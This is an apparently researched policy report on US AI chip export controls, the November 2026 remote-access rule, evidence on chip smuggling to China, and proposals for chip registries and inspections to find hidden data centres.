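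The White House also seemed unhappy with the draft. One official told Axios that it did not reflect President Trump's position on export controls, and another called it a very early set of ideas. The administration withdrew it by 13 March, before formally proposing it. Three days later the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose packages of chips, models and services to sell abroad with government backing.

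### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November, Chinese companies could lawfully get around the chip controls by renting chips in a data centre outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a BIS opinion from January 2009. BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, because the customer received no controlled hardware, software or technology, and it confirmed that view in 2014. The distinction mattered little until renting became the normal way to get computing power for AI.

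The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap without declaring every cloud rental an export. It attaches the licence to the chips. A seller now needs one if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or an embargoed country. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. BIS reviews the applications case by case. (The rule calls AI chips "SI semiconductors" because a recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It has nothing to do with superintelligence in the sense of the proposed bans.)

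The computing power becomes significant above 12,000,000 TPP. To express that in H100s, divide by the TPP of one chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is about 330 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take nearly four months to perform the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips for a modest training run or a medium-sized service without triggering the requirement, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model.

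The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading work over several linked sites. The threshold applies separately to each site that is not linked, so a Chinese company could rent from several of them. If it connected them to train one model, they might then count as linked. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers apart from the rest, and to send BIS comments on how it adds sites together.

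Sellers must investigate who ultimately owns or controls their customers, since a company in Singapore may have a Chinese parent. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so avoiding obvious questions does not protect a seller. The rule also overrides the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts.

The requirement can apply long after a sale. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys chips to serve local customers and two years later starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company. Its owner or operator would need a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export.

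Data centres that already provided this much computing power before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but weaker for an operator content with the chips it has. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

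In one large exception, data centres do not need a licence to run "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. BIS reasons that these systems pose less of a threat to national security. But big Chinese internet companies run them on a huge scale, and the same chips can train a language model. A data centre relying on the exception therefore needs a way to know what its customer is doing with the chips.

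A separate part of the rule now requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are most likely to be diverted. The requirement applies whoever the final customer is, but it excludes companies with American headquarters. Microsoft can bring chips into its Malaysian data centres without a licence if the seller files the required reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exclusion does not extend to the control on remote access, so Microsoft's supplier would still need a licence for chips meant to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer.

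The commerce secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter controls on their own purchases. Chip factories must assume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has reduced the ways they can do so when the chip's designer comes from a country for which a licence is required.

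The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception for companies that manufacture chips abroad for permitted customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule is already binding, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it afterwards.

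### The chip bills in Congress

An agency can loosen its own rules, as BIS did in January, and some members of Congress want to make that harder. Their main bill, Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence before the sale went ahead. The bill also covers remote access, which would write part of the November policy into law and make it harder to undo than an agency rule.

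The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. An earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but after negotiations the bill would instead require them to get American permission.

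Supporters are trying to pass both bills as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported chips. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Banks got his bill into the Senate's version in July. The House passed its own version of the defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026).

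On 3 December Politico reported that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the annual defence bill, and Scott's was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal. As of 5 December 2026, none of the three was law, because both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but individual provisions can still be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia, with support from the White House, got negotiators to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips.

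### Rules on computing power at home

Governments have been much more cautious about regulating computing power inside their own borders. Executive Order 14110 required only reports. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests, and companies with clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised the regulation.

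The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is still law. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching it, or of learning that one will. The AI Act then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", though the developer can argue that it doesn't. The duties to assess and reduce risks have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer needs no approval beforehand, but the Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw a model afterwards, much as a regulator can revoke a licence.

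No democracy is known to require a licence to own AI chips within its borders, however many a company buys. The European threshold applies to models, so a company could stockpile chips and have no obligations to the Commission until it trained a large enough model. In the United States, officials deciding on permits for a huge cluster consider matters such as land, water and electricity, but not what the chips will compute.

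## How well have export licences been enforced?

Export controls are the best available test of chip licensing, because they have applied since 2022 to buyers with money and a strong reason to evade them. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China in that time. In the two largest alleged cases, the buyers were in Southeast Asia, where most companies didn't need a licence, so the controls depended on sellers, rather than licensing officials, to find out who would really use the chips.

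### How many chips have reached China

No official total of smuggled chips is known, so the figures come from outside researchers. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Their 90% range was 20,000 to 800,000, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sold. Journalists could find the dealers fairly easily because Chinese law doesn't forbid the trade. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 and the New York Times nearly 100. Sales per dealer were far less certain, so the researchers used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

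Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. It combines two calculations. One counts dealers, as CNAS did, and gives about 700,000. The other starts from the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that number to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000.

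Epoch AI's allowance for undetected smuggling is mostly guesswork. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because research on tax evasion and corporate fraud suggests similar rates, but its range runs from 10% to 80%. Two unproven cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the reported missing chips. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a lower total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. The three estimates overlap, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Zakaria extended the CNAS figure into 2025 and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers.

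SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, uses a different method and gets a larger number. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is enough for roughly 1.2 million H100s, at about 1.25 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher if many of the chips are newer models, which do more work per watt. The 1.2 million figure is towards the top of Epoch AI's range, but it also covers most of 2026.

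*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains part of the reasoning. Factories ship many more chips than data centres outside China report installing. Trade statistics show a similar gap. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. Not all of it is smuggling, because the customs category includes ordinary servers and may include some with licensed chips. Outsiders can't easily check the 1.5-gigawatt figure, because SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data to subscribers.

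| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Minimum only |

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

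### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors have proved only a small amount of smuggling compared with these totals. A plea deal accepted by the Texas company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. The Justice Department announced the case in December 2025 and argued that such chips would endanger national security in Chinese hands. According to CyberScoop, President Trump said the same day that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

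The largest prosecution began in March 2026, with charges against a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors don't name the company, but Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, identifies it as Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the three men had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that most of these went on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

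Nobody applied for a licence, because the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm and an ordinary Thai company didn't need an American licence for these chips until 19 November 2026. Super Micro's compliance staff therefore had to judge whether the firm was the real user, and the defendants allegedly gave them false documents saying it was. The size of the orders was also a warning. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred.

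If the indictment is right, the checks after delivery also failed. Super Micro audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China. The defendants are accused of filling the warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and reusing some of them when the Commerce Department sent inspectors. An inspection that only counts the machines can't detect this kind of substitution.

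Sellers' checks may have worked better in a smaller case. The Justice Department says that in April 2024 a man acting for a Thai company tried to order 500 servers and signed a certificate naming that company as the user. The deal fell through, as an earlier one had. In June 2023, one of the accused had messaged the others that more details were needed about the company, its customers and its revenue, which are harder to falsify than a certificate.

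### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Grunewald estimates that roughly 40,000 H200s have lawfully entered mainland China since the US government allowed those sales, less than a third of Megaspeed's total. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that it also sent some chips into China, and Megaspeed denies this.

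The main evidence is an audit that Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the government's request. Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. It told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many there were. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has since announced its own inventory audit. A published count by someone independent of both companies would settle much of the dispute.

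Until then, the record shows mainly how slowly the government acted. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the official timeline:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible diversion.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records.
- In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police.
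- The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Its public statement alleges no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

While it investigated Megaspeed, BIS could have required a licence for sales to the company either by putting it on the Entity List or by sending Nvidia an "is informed" letter, a notice that a seller needs a licence to supply a particular customer. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, BIS had done neither when Nvidia voluntarily cut Megaspeed off. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

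The ownership test was another weak point, because it can miss a business that depends on a Chinese lender and Chinese customers. Megaspeed would have needed a licence if its headquarters or ultimate parent had been in China, and on paper neither was. But Alibaba had reportedly lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees, who said most of the directors were based in China.

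### What Jensen Huang told Congress

CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to say he was certain that smugglers weren't getting the company's chips into China. On 1 December 2026 he answered questions from two House committees for nearly twelve hours, under oath and behind closed doors. In a more guarded prepared statement, he said he believed that Nvidia had followed the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

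By the end of the day he had agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Republican described him as having "recanted".

Huang's concession does little to establish the numbers. The Republicans' summary says he didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made, or why it had stopped selling to the company. By the committees' count, reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026), he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. Committee chairman Brian Mast said that if those answers were true, they showed "willful blindness". The answers matter for licensing because the controls relied on Nvidia to investigate its customers.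 Dent (2026) notes in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks by October.

Two days later Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators from both parties questioned him about smuggling and Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott opened by saying that diversion had put national security at risk and was still doing so.

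### The size of the enforcer

BIS has a small budget and staff for the job. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2024, about a thirteenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. That money also has to cover controls on other goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In the early 2020s BIS handled about 40,000 licence applications a year and made between 1,000 and 1,500 end-use checks, which are visits to buyers to see whether the goods are where they should be. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2023 a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

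More recent signs are mixed. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* (2026) reports that members of both parties have protested against proposed cuts to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties for violations are rising but the government is offering exporters less training. Higher fines give companies more reason to look into their customers, but they don't help an honest seller recognise a front company, and BIS leaves most of that screening to sellers.

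More officers would help only if their checks were well targeted. BIS took months to ask for Nvidia's records after opening the Megaspeed inquiry, while thousands of servers can cross a border in weeks. Grunewald says most alleged cases follow the same pattern, in which a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has a clear business use for. An agency with few inspectors could compare large orders with the buyer's data-centre capacity before the chips ship, which takes less work than searching warehouses afterwards.

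### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies obtained restricted chips through smuggling, but until the November rule they could also rent them lawfully in other countries, and large ones did so heavily. SemiAnalysis wrote that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud companies, and that Malaysia alone was building about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

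The United States keeps some control over chips that Chinese developers rent outside China. Patel and colleagues point out that it can monitor what the developers do with these chips and cut off access almost instantly, neither of which is possible with a smuggled chip. But until November, no rule required data centres to report what their Chinese customers were running.

Early accounts suggest that companies responded quickly to the November rule. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are said to be trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Nanos and colleagues collected these press reports, which cover only the first two weeks. They suggest that a rule works faster on businesses that need lenders and future deliveries than on smugglers.

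According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States, where export licences don't apply, and use it from abroad. In November a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with Chinese companies' American subsidiaries.

### Have the controls worked?

Some people conclude from this record that hardware can't be controlled. Huang called the policy "a failure" in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), though he had a commercial interest in ending it. SemiAnalysis's *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) had argued within a year of the first controls that the controls were clearly failing, partly because Chinese factories were making better chips than expected. Smuggling has since strengthened that case. If the top of Epoch AI's range is right, smugglers supplied most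 of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. The newest chips also got through. By July 2025 the Financial Times found that Nvidia's B200, then only months into large-scale production, was widely available in China and the most sought-after chip on the market there.

Others think the controls work, but imperfectly. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser who works at the think tank FDD, told a House committee in January 2026 that a shortage of advanced chips was the "central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI (FDD, 2026). The price of smuggled chips is also evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI says they may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers wouldn't pay that if they could easily get the chips another way. Buyers of smuggled chips therefore get fewer for the same money, and without the manufacturer's normal support.

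China's share of the world's AI computing power also looks small. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's total and 3% of the world's, China has about 9%, not counting what it rents abroad. Before the controls, China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers all chips and the second only Nvidia's sales, but the difference is large.

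Cluster size is harder to interpret. In 2024 SemiAnalysis estimated that the largest known Chinese clusters were about a third the size of the largest American ones. It thought China had enough chips to build the world's largest training cluster but had spread them over many sites. Smuggling may have helped scatter them, since one dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. But an operation on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case could supply a frontier cluster by itself.

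The evidence so far suggests that the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China but haven't stopped determined buyers from getting it. That is useful for slowing a competitor, but would be much less useful for a scheme like Scher and colleagues' treaty, which has to stop even a single large secret cluster.

Better data could show how many chips evade the controls. The most direct test would be to check how many of a random sample of chips sold in Southeast Asia are still there, which would replace the guess about undetected smuggling with a measurement. Regular records of Chinese black-market prices could also show whether chips were getting through easily. If they were, the mark-up would fall towards the cost of transport, though a drop in demand could also lower it. For frontier training, the most important measures are the number of restricted chips in China's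 largest clusters and the time between a chip's release and its arrival there in bulk.

The gap between American and Chinese models is a poorer test, although politicians often cite it. The senators who wrote to the Commerce Department in November mentioned estimates that China was six to nine months behind. Chinese developers could be that close because of smuggled chips, rented chips, Chinese-made chips or better algorithms, and each would call for a different response.

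### Why licensing owners at home would be different

An export agency has to find chips in countries where it has few powers. BIS went to Megaspeed's site with Singaporean police, but it can't send inspectors into a Chinese data centre to look for smuggled servers. The final buyer in China breaks no Chinese law by owning them and risks little beyond losing its money, though its American supplier could go to prison.

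A government that licensed chip owners in its own country could get a search warrant, examine electricity bills and seize the chips. It could also punish a company that used them without a licence, which in most cases would be a large business with shareholders, auditors and employees who might report it. Smugglers earn a mark-up because the chips are scarce in China, whereas an American cloud company can buy them openly at the normal price. The cloud company would have a reason to hide them only if the licence were expensive or the government seemed likely to refuse it.

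On the other hand, the authority would have much more to watch. Export officials concentrate on chips that leave the country, but a domestic licence would cover chips that stay, possibly for many years and through several owners. If the licence limited how the chips could be used, inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing. The Super Micro case suggests that even confirming that a server exists and works can be difficult.

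Domestic controls might also make export controls work better. Nanos and colleagues believe that more of China's smuggled chips are re-exported from the United States than from any other country. An American dealer can currently buy thousands of chips without telling the government, so officials may not learn about them until they turn up abroad.

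## Could a government register every AI chip?

With a chip registry, officials would learn of a dealer's purchase of thousands of chips when it happened. No government is known to run one for AI chips. A nearly complete record of new chips looks achievable, because a few factories make almost all of them. Chips already in use are harder to record. Most belong to a handful of companies that could report them within months, but officials would have no sure way of finding the rest.

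### Following a chip from factory to scrap

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an international directory of chip owners as part of a larger system for inspecting training runs. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) A year later Convergence Analysis, a research group, assessed a simpler American registry that BIS would run.

Registration would begin at manufacture. Makers already give most AI chips a serial number and often burn it into the silicon, where software can read it. A forger can copy a number, so a stronger design would also give each processor a secret cryptographic key. The owner would prove the chip's identity by having it sign a message with that key. The key would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, since someone could move a separate component to another board. Convergence Analysis thought such security features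 would be hard to build and probably possible to bypass, and expected any American registry to start without them.

The maker would then enter the chip's number, model and first owner in the registry. Shavit would start tracking chips even earlier, because factories print many of them on one silicon wafer and often send it elsewhere for cutting and packaging. The last holder of a missing wafer or chip would be held responsible for it.

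The buyer and seller would both confirm each sale, perhaps within a week, because a seller reporting alone could claim to have sold chips it had kept. Buyers would also have to name the people or companies that ultimately control them. American companies already report transfers of weapons and military technology, so Convergence Analysis saw a clear precedent for a domestic rule, but it found none for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. BIS could threaten to cut off companies that refused, but allies would probably object to the United States monitoring their trade.

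A registry that recorded only sales would miss chips that companies design for their own use. Google, for example, held TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The registry would therefore need to record chips when companies install them, even if they are never sold. It would also need to record rentals to capture most of the hardware used by OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of it, according to Epoch AI.

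Owners would periodically confirm that they still had their chips. A refundable deposit could encourage them to keep their entries up to date. For example, the maker could deposit 5% of a chip's price, which the registered owner would get back over five years. On a $40,000 chip the deposit would be $2,000, enough to make an ordinary company do the paperwork. But a smuggler would be willing to forfeit it, given the mark-up on smuggled chips in China.

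Finally, the owner would report when a chip was lost, stolen or destroyed. Officials would need to investigate reports covering many chips, because an owner could easily hide chips by falsely reporting them scrapped. Officials could drop older models from the registry once those no longer mattered for advanced AI.

### What spot inspections can catch

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. An owner who didn't want inspectors in the building could send the selected servers to a neutral site.

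Random checks are a cheap way to find out whether registered chips are missing. If a fraction *m* of them has gone and an inspector checks *n*, the chance of discovering at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If 1% of a company's chips are missing, 230 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If 0.1% are missing, the same chance takes about 2,300 checks. These numbers barely change with fleet size, so a company with a million chips needs little more checking than one with 50,000. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed at first failed to find about 50,000 of 136,000 chips. If those chips had really been gone, five random checks would have had about a 90% chance of revealing that some were missing.

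The calculation assumes that the owner can't cheat the inspector. Inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves and see them before the owner could borrow replacements. They would also need to read the number from a working chip, because dummy servers like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme could carry convincing labels.

Checking what a chip has been doing takes much more work than registering it. Shavit estimates that inspectors would need to examine 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run of about 10^25 FLOP, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

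That estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock has passed 40 million, as its growth rate implies, the same formula gives about 310 inspectors. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, like the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, would require about ten times as many inspectors. The method also depends on firmware that occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory. Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

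Even simple checks would strain BIS's small staff. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls on-site inspection effective but labour-intensive. It suggests that BIS could accredit outside auditors, though no such system exists yet. Convergence Analysis thought a president could order BIS to set up a registry immediately, but that BIS might be unable to enforce it without more money from Congress.

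### New chips and old ones

Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to work no matter how small a cluster the rules cover, because officials would follow each chip from the factory. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, and fewer still make the most advanced AI chips. A factory for such chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could try to stop its production, although Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether this is technically possible. They don't settle how the United States would check a Chinese registry of Huawei's chips, or how China would check an American registry.

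A registry limited to new chips would still become useful quickly. If the world's AI computing power keeps doubling every seven months, chips made after the start date would provide half of it after seven months and about 90% after two years. That would be enough to show who was building the largest clusters. But the registry would miss tens of millions of H100-equivalents in older chips, far too many to ignore under a treaty that requires every cluster of more than 16 to be declared.

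Registering most of the older chips might be easier than it sounds. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. All five are American, so Congress could require them to report their chips, including those in foreign data centres. The law would provide much less information about the remaining 29%, whose owners include those most likely to hide chips.

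### How much outsiders already know

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips could be hidden. They give a world total of 20.2 million AI chips, and Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these (78%) to the specific companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a group, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

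These figures are probably H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. They closely match Epoch AI's estimate that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that perhaps 16 million were in operation. A registry would have to count physical chips, and that total could be quite different because one newer chip may count as several H100-equivalents.

The word "traced" also suggests more precision than the data allow. Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives its ownership figures from chip makers' revenue, not from serial numbers or delivery records. It divides the estimated sales among large buyers using analysts' reports and the buyers' capital spending. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction to Oracle's figures, which had inflated the "other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents. That error was about as large as the stock that worries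 Koopmanschap and Barten, who think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the world's AI chips. That figure probably comes from late 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By 3 December 2026 the share had risen to an estimated 46% of working AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 99 sites. The largest by computing power is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

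Epoch AI, a small research group, has located perhaps half of the world's AI computing power without being able to compel anyone to answer, though it had help from the companies. It usually learns of a site from an announcement, a news story or another database, then confirms it with satellite images and building permits. A newspaper report led its researchers to Madison County, Mississippi, where they recognised Amazon's buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. The owner of a secret data centre would avoid providing such clues. Epoch AI also says that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant share of the world's AI chips.

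### When a data centre becomes too small to find

Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a method of enforcement stops working. Governments could lower their thresholds to keep up with better algorithms, but below this point they could no longer find violators.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the breaking point for hidden data centres at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their evidence comes mainly from the cooling equipment and electricity use of sites that nobody is trying to hide.

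| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide using at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10,000-chip site stands out because it produces so much heat for its size. It could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers next to a small building is suspicious. Smaller sites don't stand out in this way because they use the same kinds of cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

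Electricity records are less distinctive. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, so a steady 10-megawatt load doesn't prove that someone is training AI. A 100-kilowatt load could belong to any of millions of American businesses. An owner with private generators might not appear in the grid's records.

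Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of a program, written by Joshua Clymer, that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's detection limit could be as low as about 3.2 megawatts, or about 3,200 H100-equivalents.

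The 10,000 figure could also be too optimistic, because it relies on data centres having visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips without any obvious external cooling equipment. Satellites can see these buildings, but an analyst looking only for cooling towers or fans might mistake them for warehouses. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

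A cluster of any size would be harder to detect if its owner deliberately hid it. An owner could put chips underground, generate power on site and keep the training network off the internet. Sensors that pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment have to be close by, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They treat the million or so unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. That limit assumes companies with known chips haven't secretly lent them to anyone.

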